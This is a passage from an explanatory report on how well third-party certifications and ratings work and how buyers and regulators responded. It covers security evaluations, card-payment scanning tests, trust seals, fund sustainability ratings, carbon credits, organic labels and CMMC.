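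Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the approved list did not contain the latest versions, and 7 that it lacked products they needed. The list nevertheless grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 four years later, largely because a federal policy had required evaluated products in national security systems since July 2002. Vendors could shorten the work by asking NIAP to validate only the changes in a new version, but delays continued. NIAP's 2009 list, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, includes a database scanning tool that entered evaluation in March 2007 and was due to finish in December 2008, a date by then postponed to February 2009.

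GAO found opinions about the benefits of evaluation but little data. Fifteen of the 18 agencies said evaluated products had helped them, most often in choosing what to buy. NIAP officials said an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, but the programme had not collected figures on flaws and fixes, which officials blamed on confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors. Even a full count of fixes would not have shown whether certified products resisted attackers better. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than the rest.

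### Fixed profiles and the European scheme

The countries in the scheme eventually decided that examining extensive design documents brought no benefit. They moved towards protection profiles that specify narrow features and the tests for each. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, was not worth its cost. It kept only tightly specified tests of particular functions.

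Under this approach the government sets the same evaluation requirements for every firewall, so buyers can compare certificates and vendors have less room to leave out an awkward feature. NIAP (2023) promises vendors more predictability, greater speed and lower cost, but these claims come from the scheme's own brochure, and none concerns whether certified products are harder to attack. A fixed profile addresses the complaint that vendors choose their own scope, but it also covers less of the product.

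International recognition has narrowed as well. In 2006, countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a testing laboratory's guide, now puts the general limit at EAL2.

The European Union kept the Common Criteria but replaced its members' separate schemes with a single one, EUCC. It took effect at the end of February 2025, according to *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, a sales page from the laboratory CCLab, and certificates issued under the old national schemes during the transition stay valid for five years. EUCC is voluntary and has two grades, "substantial" and "high", which depend largely on how skilled an attacker the laboratory imitates. CCLab advertises an EAL4 evaluation with extras in four months. If customers usually get that, the delay is a fraction of what it was in 2006, though an advertisement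 is poor evidence of the typical case.

### Security rules for shops that take cards

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace most security certification in banking to the 1970 Defense Department study that also led to the Orange Book. The best-known scheme for merchants is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and other card brands writes it, and banks require every merchant that handles card data to comply.

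The card payment rules cover much more than outsiders check. Only large merchants, roughly those with more than a million card transactions a year, face an audit in person. The others fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which a security company probes their website from outside. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, sorted the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire and found that a scanner could verify 31 of them, or 9%, so the bank relies on the merchant's word for the rest.

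The merchant also picks the scanning company and pays it. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported complaints that some merchants wanted the cheapest and easiest certificate available. One critic said the system seemed "set up not to find vulnerabilities", though he ran a company that sold website security testing.

### A shop built to fail

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. Six of them, such as storing card security codes in the database, are invisible from outside, so a scanner could in principle detect the other 29. The card industry's rules require merchants to fix 26 of those.

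For each scanner, the researchers ordered a scan of the shop with every flaw in place. They fixed only what the scanner told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until they had the smallest set of repairs that earned a certificate. Then they counted the remaining flaws. They did not name the scanning companies because some companies' terms forbid customers to publish test results. Those terms also keep merchants and banks from comparing the companies.

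| Scanner | Approved by the card council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | About 25 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop with serious flaws, and none detected that it sent customers' login details unencrypted. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results because one uses the other's equipment, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same scan.

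Some of the failures came from the difficulty of the task. The scanners sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, so they were looking for weaknesses in its code, and four specialist website scanners the researchers later tried also missed most of these weaknesses. But the difficulty does not excuse passing flaws that a scanner had already found. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only two required a repair. In the body of the paper, Rahaman and colleagues conclude that five of the six broke the council's scanning guidelines.

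Scanner 2, the most thorough, also created unnecessary work for the merchant. It reported a database flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. The test covered only four of the 97 companies then on the council's list, too few to give a reliable error rate for the whole industry. It also included only two unapproved scanners, so it cannot show whether approved ones do better.

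### Live shops and breached shops

The researchers then ran 17 non-intrusive checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that the rules require merchants to fix, and 43% had two or more. These figures don't measure how often scanners err, because the researchers assumed the merchants had passed a scan but did not check. Some may have sent their banks poor scan results that nobody read.

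One item also strongly influences the 86%. About 63% of the sites loaded external scripts without checking whether they had been altered, which is a real weakness but takes some effort to exploit. Cruder mistakes were rarer, with about 14% of sites not redirecting visitors to an encrypted connection and 5% leaving a database port open to the internet. None of the 288 shops from the most popular sites had an open database port, but 27 of the 105 from the least popular group did.

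Breach investigations give some support to the standard itself. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* states that its investigators had never found a breached organisation in full compliance. In 2016, companies that failed an interim assessment lacked 13.0% of the required controls on average, while the average across all companies was 5.8%, so about 45% must have failed. If compliance made no difference, roughly 55% of breached companies should have been compliant too. However, investigators know where to look after a theft and search harder than an assessor on a routine visit. Target, for example, had passed as compliant before thieves took data on 40 million cards from it in 2013. Verizon also has an interest in the finding because it sells compliance assessments.

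### Changes to the card rules since 2019

Rahaman and colleagues sent their results to the council, which passed the paper to the firms that test scanning companies for approval. The council said that it already removed or warned scanning companies after complaints, and that it kept changing the tests so that the companies could not memorize them.

The standard has changed more visibly. The council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and retired the old version two years later. Since 31 March 2025, the new version has required merchants to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and make sure that nobody has tampered with them, which addresses the most common serious flaw in the 2019 survey. But two months before that deadline, the council dropped the requirement from the short questionnaire for merchants that outsource all their card handling. Those merchants now only confirm that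 their site is not open to attacks through scripts. Many small shops are therefore vouching for their own sites again, without an outside check that might have caught the problem.

### Cyber Essentials: a short list that may work

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, has a much narrower scope. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates, with critical updates installed within 14 days. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and a certifier reviews the answers. For the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier tests the systems. The scheme is designed to stop common attacks from the internet, the kind most small organisations face, and does not guarantee protection against a skilled intruder.

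The figure most often quoted in favour of Cyber Essentials comes from the UK government, which says that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Claims are a better measure than most certification schemes have, because they record actual harm and insurers count them for their own reasons.

Careful firms may be more likely to certify, and would have made few claims anyway, but this could explain the whole 92% gap only if careful firms claimed at less than a twelfth of the rate of careless ones. That is the difference required even if every certified firm is careful and no uncertified firm is. If more than 8% of certified firms were careless, no difference between the two kinds of firm would be large enough to explain the gap without some effect from the scheme.

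Certified firms may also be smaller than uncertified ones. A firm with ten staff offers attackers fewer openings than one with a thousand, and the scheme includes free insurance for British organisations with a turnover under £20 million, which may draw many small firms into the certified group. Size and carefulness together could account for a good part of the gap. Careful firms may already have had the five controls when they applied. In that case the controls work, but the certificate only identifies the firms that have them, which would be useful to an insurer but not to a government hoping to change firms' behaviour.

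Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the problem of which firms apply for certification by studying the controls instead of the firms. They took 200 known software vulnerabilities, worked out how attackers could use them against small companies' networks, and judged that the five controls would block or weaken the great majority. This supports the choice of controls, but the analysis was theoretical and assumed that firms implement them properly.

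A fairer test of the certificate would use firms that had no real choice about getting it. Since 2014 the UK government has required Cyber Essentials from suppliers on some contracts, and many firms certified because a customer insisted. If their insurance claims fell after certification, compared with those of similar suppliers whose contracts had no such rule, the firms' existing carefulness would be a poor explanation for the drop. CMMC, the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors, could supply the same comparison.

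## How buyers responded

TRUSTe, the card industry's scanning companies and the software security laboratories could keep selling certificates with serious weaknesses only because there was still demand for them. Buyers have responded to certificates and ratings in four ways: they trusted them, wrote them into contracts, compared them with other sources, or stopped buying. Trust is the best documented response because companies that sell ratings and seals have given researchers data on real customers.

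### Fund investors and the globe ratings

On 1 March 2016 Morningstar, a financial research company, began rating the sustainability of more than 20,000 mutual funds, which together held over $8 trillion. It averaged the Sustainalytics scores of the companies in each fund, weighted by size of holding, and ranked the fund against others of the same type. The best 10% of each type got five globes, the worst 10% got one, and the rest got two, three or four. Each fund's web page showed the globes as a large picture, with the percentile rank and the underlying score in smaller print.

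Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, used the launch of the globe ratings as a natural experiment. Investors could already look up the funds' holdings and Sustainalytics scores, so the launch made the information easier to see without changing the funds. In the nine months before the launch, funds that would get one globe and funds that would get five attracted money at similar rates. Over the next 11 months, compared with the average fund, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size in new money and one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings brought between $24 billion and $32 billion into five-globe funds and took between $12 billion and $15 billion out of one-globe funds.

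Investors responded only to the globe rating; neither the percentile rank nor the underlying score had an effect of its own. Two or four globes made no measurable difference compared with three. After controls for a fund's size, age, fees, past returns and star rating, one-globe funds lost an extra 0.40% of their assets a month (t-statistic −3.38) and five-globe funds gained an extra 0.33% (2.35). A $1 billion fund in the bottom tenth therefore lost about an extra $4 million a month, while a fund ranked a percentile or two higher apparently avoided most of that loss.

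Many of these investors probably misunderstood what they were buying. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what "sustainability" meant in a company, 79% included its environmental practices and no other subject reached 50%, but the Sustainalytics scores also covered social conduct and governance. In a separate experiment, business students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns at lower risk. The researchers found no sign that five-globe funds earned more, though the test covered only 11 months. Sussman sat on an advisory board at Morningstar, which supplied the data.

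The globe ratings relied on one agency, Sustainalytics, and other agencies often rated the same companies differently. Averaging over a fund's many holdings would cancel some of the errors, but not those that come from what Sustainalytics chose to measure. Sustainalytics later reversed its scale, so that lower scores became better. Billio and colleagues cite a study by Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, which found that some investors then bought shares they thought the agency had upgraded, even when the opposite was true.

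Industry-wide totals for sustainable funds are a poorer guide to trust in ratings, because investors withdraw money over poor returns, political opposition and lost trust in the labels, and the totals don't separate these causes. Hartzmark and Sussman could isolate the effect of the label because they compared funds of the same type in the same month and controlled for past returns. Their data end in January 2017, so testing whether trust has since faded would require a similar comparison around a later change in the ratings.

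### Shoppers and trust seals

*The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer, where a large seal provider had shown its seal to a random subset of visitors. It found strong evidence that the seal made a purchase more likely.

A larger test gives a better idea of the effect's size. In *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, Özpolat (2011) studied 493 shops whose seal provider had checked their identity, finances and track record. Between January and October 2007, the provider showed its seal to a random half of the shops' visitors.

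| | Seal shown | Seal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping carts | 142,497 | 145,672 |
| Average cart value | $257 | $255 |
| Carts that ended in a purchase | 25.1% | 23.3% |

Visitors who saw the seal completed about 7.5% more of their carts. Özpolat's regression implies a rise of about 11%, but the plain comparison is the safer figure because the seal was displayed at random, which made the two groups alike. A shop with $1 million of sales would sell about $75,000 more. Even at TRUSTe's top fee of $7,999, a seal with that effect would pay for itself if the shop kept more than 11 cents of each extra dollar, which helps explain why so many sites renewed.

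The seal helped small shops most. In Özpolat's regression, it raised the odds of a purchase by about 32% at a shop with hardly any sales, and the benefit disappeared at about $3 million of sales over the period. The benefit also faded as a shopper returned to the same shop, disappearing by about the fourth repeat purchase. Shoppers therefore relied on the seal when they knew least about the seller, which is also when a dishonest seller could most easily cheat them.

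Shops that displayed one or two other seals did better than those with none, but beyond two, more seals went with fewer purchases. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) likewise reports that more than two seals can reduce purchases. The evidence on the number of seals is weaker because the provider randomised only its own seal, and shops that display many seals may differ in other ways.

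The larger test did not compare the seal with a meaningless badge, so it shows that the seal increased sales but not that shoppers were responding to the provider's checks. A seal that any shop could buy might have worked just as well. If so, the untrustworthy sites that Edelman found with TRUSTe's seal were getting the sales benefit they paid for.

### Certificates as a condition of the contract

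Business customers often refuse to sign with a software supplier that has no SOC 2 report, so suppliers keep buying the reports whether or not anyone reads them. DeepDelver alleged that some customers never read them, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous author with a grievance.

Reading a report is worth the trouble when

r · B > c

Reading a SOC 2 report pays only if the chance that it changes the customer's decision, multiplied by the loss the customer would then avoid, exceeds the cost of reading it. If a security analyst's half-day costs $500 and a bad supplier would cost the customer $20,000, reading must change the decision more than once in 40 times. Nearly all SOC 2 reports that reach a customer are favourable, so a sensible customer may file them unread.

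Bad reports should not survive just because few customers read them carefully. If a supplier has 500 customers and each independently has a 1% chance of reading the report carefully, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. But that reader sees only one report, and the most damaging evidence against Delve came from comparing hundreds. Because the reports are confidential, a customer who does find a fault also has no easy way to warn the others.

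The person who requires a certificate also has little to gain from checking how sound it is. A purchasing manager who hires a supplier without the required certificate will take the blame if something goes wrong, while one who accepted a weak certificate followed the rules. US agencies ordered to buy C2 systems behaved in much the same way.

### Using several ratings

An investor who doubts one ESG rating can buy others. Suppose that every pair of raters correlates at 0.54, the average that Berg and colleagues found, and that their errors are independent. The share of variation in an average of k ratings that comes from what the raters have in common is then

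k · 0.54 ÷ [1 + (k − 1) · 0.54]

| Ratings averaged | Share that is common to the raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 6 | 88% |

The second rating adds the most, so an investor with a limited budget would do well to buy two or three. These figures are a best case, because the raters' errors are probably not fully independent.

Share prices suggest that at least some investors compare raters. According to Billio and colleagues, Gibson, Krueger and Schmidt used data from seven providers and found that shares of companies with more disagreement between their ratings earned higher returns, which could be compensation for uncertainty. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found that these companies' share prices also moved more. But a company that is hard to understand for other reasons will probably divide the raters and have a volatile share price, so neither result proves that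 investors were reacting to the ratings. Unlike professionals, ordinary savers who see only Morningstar's globes have no second rating to compare them with.

### How a carbon credit comes to exist

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company that buys credits can set them against its own emissions. Bennett's *Looking Back* traces the trade to conservation organisations in the late 1980s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set up the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries count projects in poorer ones towards their emissions targets and was fully running by 2005. A voluntary market grew alongside it for companies that had no legal duty to buy.

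The developer of a project follows a methodology, a set of rules for calculating reductions, from a crediting programme such as Verra or the Gold Standard. After an auditor accepted by the programme has checked the calculation, the programme issues credits into a registry. Once a buyer uses a credit to offset emissions, the registry retires it so that nobody can use it again. The basic calculation is

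credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is what would have happened without the project, and leakage is the pollution the project pushes elsewhere, such as when logging moves to the next forest. Nobody can observe the baseline. Suppose a developer estimates that people would have cleared 1,000 hectares of a forest, and they clear only 400. At 500 tonnes a hectare, with no leakage, the project earns 300,000 credits. If people would actually have cleared only 550 hectares, the project prevented only 75,000 tonnes of emissions, and three quarters of the credits represent no reduction.

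A buyer can use a carbon credit that represents no real emissions reduction just like a valid one, so using it doesn't expose the problem the way a breakdown exposes a bad used car. Both sides even gain from a generous baseline, since the seller has more credits to sell and the buyer pays less for each.

### How many credits represent real reductions

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues compared the credits issued with the reductions that independent researchers had measured. They searched nearly 65,000 studies and kept those that used experiments or a credible comparison group. Fourteen covered 2,346 carbon projects, and another 51 covered similar work that earned no credits. Their "offset achievement ratio" is real reductions divided by credits issued, which comes to 25% in the forest example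 above.

| Project type | Real reductions as a share of credits |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories | 68% |
| Protecting forests from clearance | 25% |
| Destroying waste SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% |

The projects had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued to date. Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million of them, about five sixths, did not represent real reductions.

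Adverse selection explains much of the American forest result. The rules often set the baseline at the regional average carbon per hectare for that type of forest. One of the studies, covering 90 projects, found that owners who joined had been cutting less timber than average for decades. They could earn credits for having more carbon than average without changing anything, much as a site could meet TRUSTe's criteria without treating its users any better.

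The Chinese wind result depends on whether developers would have built the wind farms without credits. Credits brought in little compared with electricity sales, and the researchers found no significant evidence that farms receiving credits were less viable than farms built without them.

For cookstoves, the problem was measurement. In an Indian trial, researchers gave efficient stoves to a random 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. About 40% of the households with a new stove kept using the old one. Most methodologies rely to some extent on short surveys, in which people may give the answer they think project staff want. The method that meters stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits.

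Two independent research teams assessed the same 26 forest protection projects and estimated real reductions at 10.5% and 18.5% of credits. Their estimates for individual projects correlated at only 0.4, lower than the average correlation between ESG agencies' ratings. Both teams found large shortfalls, so that general conclusion is much more reliable than the figure for any one project.

The overall figure could be too low because Probst and colleagues counted a type of project as achieving nothing when its studies found no statistically significant reduction, and such studies can miss a small real effect. It could also be too high because several studies checked only some of the ways a project can overstate its reductions. The total includes Chinese wind credits from the official Kyoto scheme, so it covers more than the credits that companies bought voluntarily.

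### Trade collapsed, but use did not

Voluntary buyers had begun to pull back well before that review appeared in November 2024. *Quality takes the lead*, from Green Earth, a company in the trade, gives prices and values up to 2023. Forest Trends' *Benchmark Report Finds the Voluntary Carbon Market in Transition* (2025) gives the percentage changes for 2024. The tonnages and the 2024 row in this table are calculated from those figures.

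| Year | Average price per tonne | Tonnes traded | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.04 | About 500 million | About $2 billion |
| 2022 | $7.37 | About 250 million | Close to $2 billion |
| 2023 | $6.53 | About 110 million | $723 million |
| 2024 | About $6.20 | About 83 million | About $510 million |

In three years the value of the trade fell by about three quarters and the number of tonnes traded by about five sixths. Prices rose in 2022, which suggests that buyers had become choosier, because a general loss of interest would normally have pushed prices down.

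Companies that bought credits to use them used nearly as many as before. Forest Trends reports that retirements held fairly steady in 2024. Carbon Direct's *Key trends in the 2026 voluntary carbon market* (2026) puts them at 157 million tonnes in 2025, down 7%, and Sylvera's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* puts them at 168 million, down 4.5%. Most of the lost trade must therefore have come from people who bought credits to hold or resell. Retirements are about twice the trade reported for 2024, so the reported trades miss a good part of the market.

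Measured by what users spend, the market grew from $980 million in 2024 to $1.04 billion in 2025, according to Sylvera. This latest figure is not comparable with the 2021 peak, which measures trade.

Distrust was probably only one cause of the decline. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Market Insights Brief* (2026) surveyed 48 developers and intermediaries, who most often blamed failed sales on price and on buyers who were not ready. Two thirds of sales conversations ended at the first, exploratory stage. Buyers may not tell sellers their real reasons, but the sellers' answers are consistent with many companies having no pressing reason to buy. Carbone's *OER needs air cover, not just an obligation* describes a new scheme that publicly recognizes companies for taking responsibility for emissions they have not yet cut. In a survey of large companies that received 27 responses, 82% said they knew the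 scheme very well, but only 12% were preparing to take part and another 12% already had an approach in place.

Developers have not cut supply to match. Programmes issued 8% more credits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the World Bank's 2026 figures as reported by Emirates7. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* page puts the stock of unretired credits at almost 1 billion tonnes in 2024, enough for about six years at the recent rate of use.

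### Whether better credits sell for more

Some of the remaining buyers now look for a second opinion from ratings agencies such as Sylvera and MSCI, which grade carbon projects by letter. Prices now differ more by rating. MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025* reports that credits it rated BBB or higher rose from an average of $5.60 in 2024 to $6.80 in 2025. Their premium over lower-rated credits widened from $2.90 to $5.10, which implies that the lower-rated ones fell from about $2.70 to $1.70. By the end of 2025 the premium was over $7, or around 360%.

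Part of that gap reflects the type of project, because buyers pay more for tree-planting credits than for many other kinds, whatever their rating. Sylvera's full report, *The State of Carbon Credits 2025* (2026), accounts for this by comparing high and low ratings within the same type of forest project, and also describes a growing premium for quality. These prices seem to confirm the value of the ratings that both companies sell. A premium shows that buyers believe the ratings, as fund investors believed Morningstar's globes, but it is little evidence that the better-rated projects cut more emissions.

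In 2023 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body, published ten Core Carbon Principles, which define a good carbon credit. It approves crediting programmes and types of credit, which can then carry its label. According to the trade article *Carbon pricing covers 29% of global emissions*, the World Bank's 2026 report shows that credits with better ratings and integrity labels often sell for more. That finding combines ratings and labels, so it does not isolate the Core Carbon Principles label's effect on price.

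The Council does not assess each project, which leaves room for adverse selection. If a methodology has a weak baseline, the project owners who can exploit it will still be the most eager to apply. A stricter baseline would reduce this problem, so the label's value depends heavily on which methodologies the Council accepts.

Buyers pay the highest prices for carbon credits that have not been issued yet. Sylvera counted $12.25 billion of these advance purchase deals in 2025, up from $3.95 billion in 2024, at an average of $160 a tonne. Few companies buy this way. According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, Microsoft bought more than 80% of credits from novel methods of removing carbon dioxide in 2024 and 2025. A buyer that large can afford to examine projects itself, so it needs certification much less.

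### Which buyers noticed, and how long it took

Outside researchers found the faults in privacy seals, ESG ratings, card scans and carbon credits, and a leak exposed Delve. The people who relied on these certificates generally did not discover the faults by using them. Even after the evidence was public, buyers responded in very different ways.

| Market | Sales or evaluations began | Buyers' visible response | Years until the response |
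|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy seals | 1997 | None; TRUSTe's successor still sells them | |
| ESG ratings | 1983 | No retreat; more than 140 agencies by 2022 | |
| SOC 2 reports | 2011 | At least one Delve client sought a new report in 2026 | 15 |
| Operating system evaluations | 1982 | US scheme gave up broad evaluations in 2014 | 32 |
| Carbon credits | Late 1980s | Voluntary trade shrank from 2022 | About 35 |

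The figure for carbon credits overstates the delay, because the early trade was tiny. The delay was about 17 years if counted from 2005, when the Kyoto scheme was fully running. The quickest response came within weeks of the allegations about Delve, but the client replaced its report and kept using SOC 2.

Carbon buyers had two advantages over online shoppers. Researchers could compare a protected forest with similar land nearby and eventually show that particular credits were worthless. Buyers also wanted the credits for their reputation, which could suffer considerably if a newspaper reported that the offsets they had advertised were worthless. Shoppers whose details leak seldom know which shop was responsible, let alone connect the leak to a seal. ESG investors can see a fund's returns every day, but they have no comparable record of how its companies behaved.

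Carbon buyers could also stop buying credits without breaking a rule, whereas a supplier whose customers insist on SOC 2 cannot drop it without breaching their requirements. A growing share of demand for credits now comes from buyers who lack that freedom. The World Bank's *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025) reported that demand from buyers with legal obligations had almost tripled in a year, while growth from voluntary buyers was negligible. Sylvera expects demand from buyers with legal obligations to overtake voluntary demand by 2027. A company that buys credits to satisfy a regulator needs eligible credits, and unless the regulator checks their quality, it has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest.

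## How standards caught up, and how long it took

Better standards usually came from governments, insurers or the profession itself, and seldom from dissatisfied buyers. Congress replaced the private organic labels, the EU put ESG raters under a supervisor, and the Pentagon tried to write certification into its contracts. In earlier cases, a fraud pushed American accountants into writing auditing rules, and fire insurers set up a laboratory. Once someone decided to act, the rules took between a few months and 13 years to arrive.

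### Organic food: a law replaces the private labels

In the early 1970s the publisher of *Organic Gardening* magazine and several groups of farmers began certifying American farms as organic. California Certified Organic Farmers, one of the best known of these groups, dates from 1973. Each group wrote its own rules, which differed on basics such as how long a field had to go without synthetic chemicals. By 1990 about 20 states had added their own laws, which also differed. A food company that bought grain from three states might have to satisfy three definitions, and a shopper could not tell a strict label from a lax one.

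In February 1989, a television report on Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, sent worried parents looking for organic fruit, and there was not enough of it. The surge in demand made the lack of a national definition of "organic" an urgent problem. A year earlier, a California distributor had put organic labels on ordinary carrots. Organic growers themselves asked Congress to define the term, because fakes undercut their prices.

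The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to have national rules in force by October 1993. USDA did not publish a draft until December 1997. The draft did not rule out irradiation, genetic engineering or sewage sludge as fertiliser, and it received more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile. The final rule of December 2000 banned all three. It applied in full from 21 October 2002, nine years late and about 30 years after the first organic certificates.

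The rule settled the criteria and the oversight of certifiers. Land must go three years without prohibited substances before an organic harvest, a USDA-accredited certifier inspects every farm each year, and sellers who misuse the word "organic" face fines. Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary who announced the rule, called the label a marketing tool and said it was not a statement about food safety. Because certification covers only how a farm operates, USDA never had to show that eating certified food leads to better health.

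Farmers still choose and pay their certifier, and fraud continued. From 2010 to 2017 Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer who had some certified fields, sold at least $142 million of grain, most of it falsely labelled organic. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison.

Simple arithmetic can expose this kind of fraud. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 certified acres that yield 120 bushels of corn an acre. If he sells 500,000 organic bushels a year, most of them are fake, because he can grow only 120,000. But each buyer sees only its own purchases, and an inspector who sees only some of the sales records cannot add up the total. USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule makes certifiers check that a farm's sales match what it could have produced. It also requires many brokers and importers to hold certificates, since grain often passes through several hands. Companies had to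 follow the rule from March 2024, more than 21 years after the national standard it enforces took effect.

### ESG ratings: a supervisor but no common method

The European Union chose to supervise ESG raters but not to prescribe their rating methods. In November 2021 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, urged its members to pay more attention to the raters. The EU published its ESG Ratings Regulation on 12 December 2024, and it has applied since 2 July 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. The first rating agency had opened 43 years before the regulation began to apply.

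*ESG Ratings*, a page by the Austrian regulator FMA, lists the rules' aims as transparency, comparability and quality. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) now supervises raters directly and can refuse them permission to operate. A rater may not sell certain other services, such as consulting and credit ratings, from the same company, and it must publish its methodologies, models and key assumptions. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, ESMA's draft technical standards still required raters to physically separate staff after a public consultation. ESMA dropped some proposed disclosures because their value did not justify the burden.

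These rules address only some of the problems researchers had found with the ratings. Li, Lou and Zhang found that after Moody's and S&P Global bought ESG agencies, those agencies inflated the ratings of their new owners' clients. The separation rules make this harder, but one group can still own both an ESG rater and a company that sells credit ratings, so it still has a commercial motive to favour its clients.

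The Regulation does less about disagreement between raters. It bars ESMA and the Commission from interfering with a rater's methods or scores. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose the weights, but differences in weights account for only about 6% of the divergence that Berg and colleagues measured. Publishing the methods may help investors more, because they could then see that one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases, though two agencies could still comply fully and give the same company opposite scores.

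The timetable gave existing raters a grace period of several months. Medium and large raters had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and apply for authorisation by 2 November. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, those that notified may keep operating until ESMA decides on their applications. Small raters had until 2 November to notify, according to ESMA's *Transitional provisions* (2026), although a table on ESMA's main page gives 2 August. According to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on publication and distribution of ESG ratings during transition period* (2026), other companies may now distribute a rating only if the rater has applied or notified and appears on ESMA's register. The detailed rules were late even so. Linklaters notes that the Commission published supplementary regulations from 28 July and applied them retroactively from 2 July.

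ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026), dated 13 August, has 13 names, five of them German and four Italian. All 13 entered under a three-year regime for small firms, which ends on 2 July 2029. A rater qualifies if it stays within at least two of three limits: assets of €5 million, turnover of €10 million and 50 employees. ESMA checks a small firm's size before adding it to the register but does not put it through full authorisation. A place on the list is therefore no evidence that the firm's ratings are good, though an investor might easily read it that way. RankiaPro, an Italian investment site, gave a similar warning about the larger raters, noting that a firm that has notified ESMA is not yet authorised.

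Britain will take longer. The Financial Conduct Authority published its final rules on 3 November 2026 and will require ESG rating providers to be authorised from 29 June 2028 (Professional Adviser, *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time*, 2026). Applications open on 24 June 2027 (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*, 2026).

### CMMC: a buyer that launched, stopped and restarted

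The US Defense Department had security criteria for its contractors before it had a certificate. Since 2016 it has required them to follow 15 basic security rules, or 110 if they hold more sensitive unclassified information. Contractors vouched for their own compliance. In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that they did not apply the rules consistently, and in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors complied.

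CMMC began with better foundations than privacy seals or ESG ratings. Its criteria drew on existing federal rules, and an accreditation body, now called The Cyber AB, oversaw the private assessors. But contractors objected to the complexity and above all to the cost of outside assessments. Small businesses make up about three quarters of the Defense Department's suppliers. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version. PubKGroup, which covers government contracts, reported that the first version would have applied to all defense contracts by 2026 and that the new one allowed most contractors to certify themselves.

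GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the redesigned programme, which has three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for defense-related information, a private assessor, every three years |
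| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | A government centre, every three years |

The department completed the rule for the programme in October 2024 and began adding the requirements to contracts on 10 November 2025, more than six years after the inspector general's report. It planned to phase them in over three years. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due on 10 November 2026, would have required certificates from private assessors for many contracts.

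The CMMC programme had far too few assessors. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, Host (2026) counted around 100 and cited experts who thought the programme needed thousands. The department estimated in its rule that about 77,000 companies would need a private assessment. With each company assessed every three years, that is about 25,700 assessments a year, or 257 per assessor, roughly one every working day. Each assessment covers 110 requirements, so even a sizeable firm would struggle to keep that pace.

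In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that department leaders could grant waivers. GAO pointed out that waivers would not fix the shortage and, if granted often enough, could defeat the programme's purpose.

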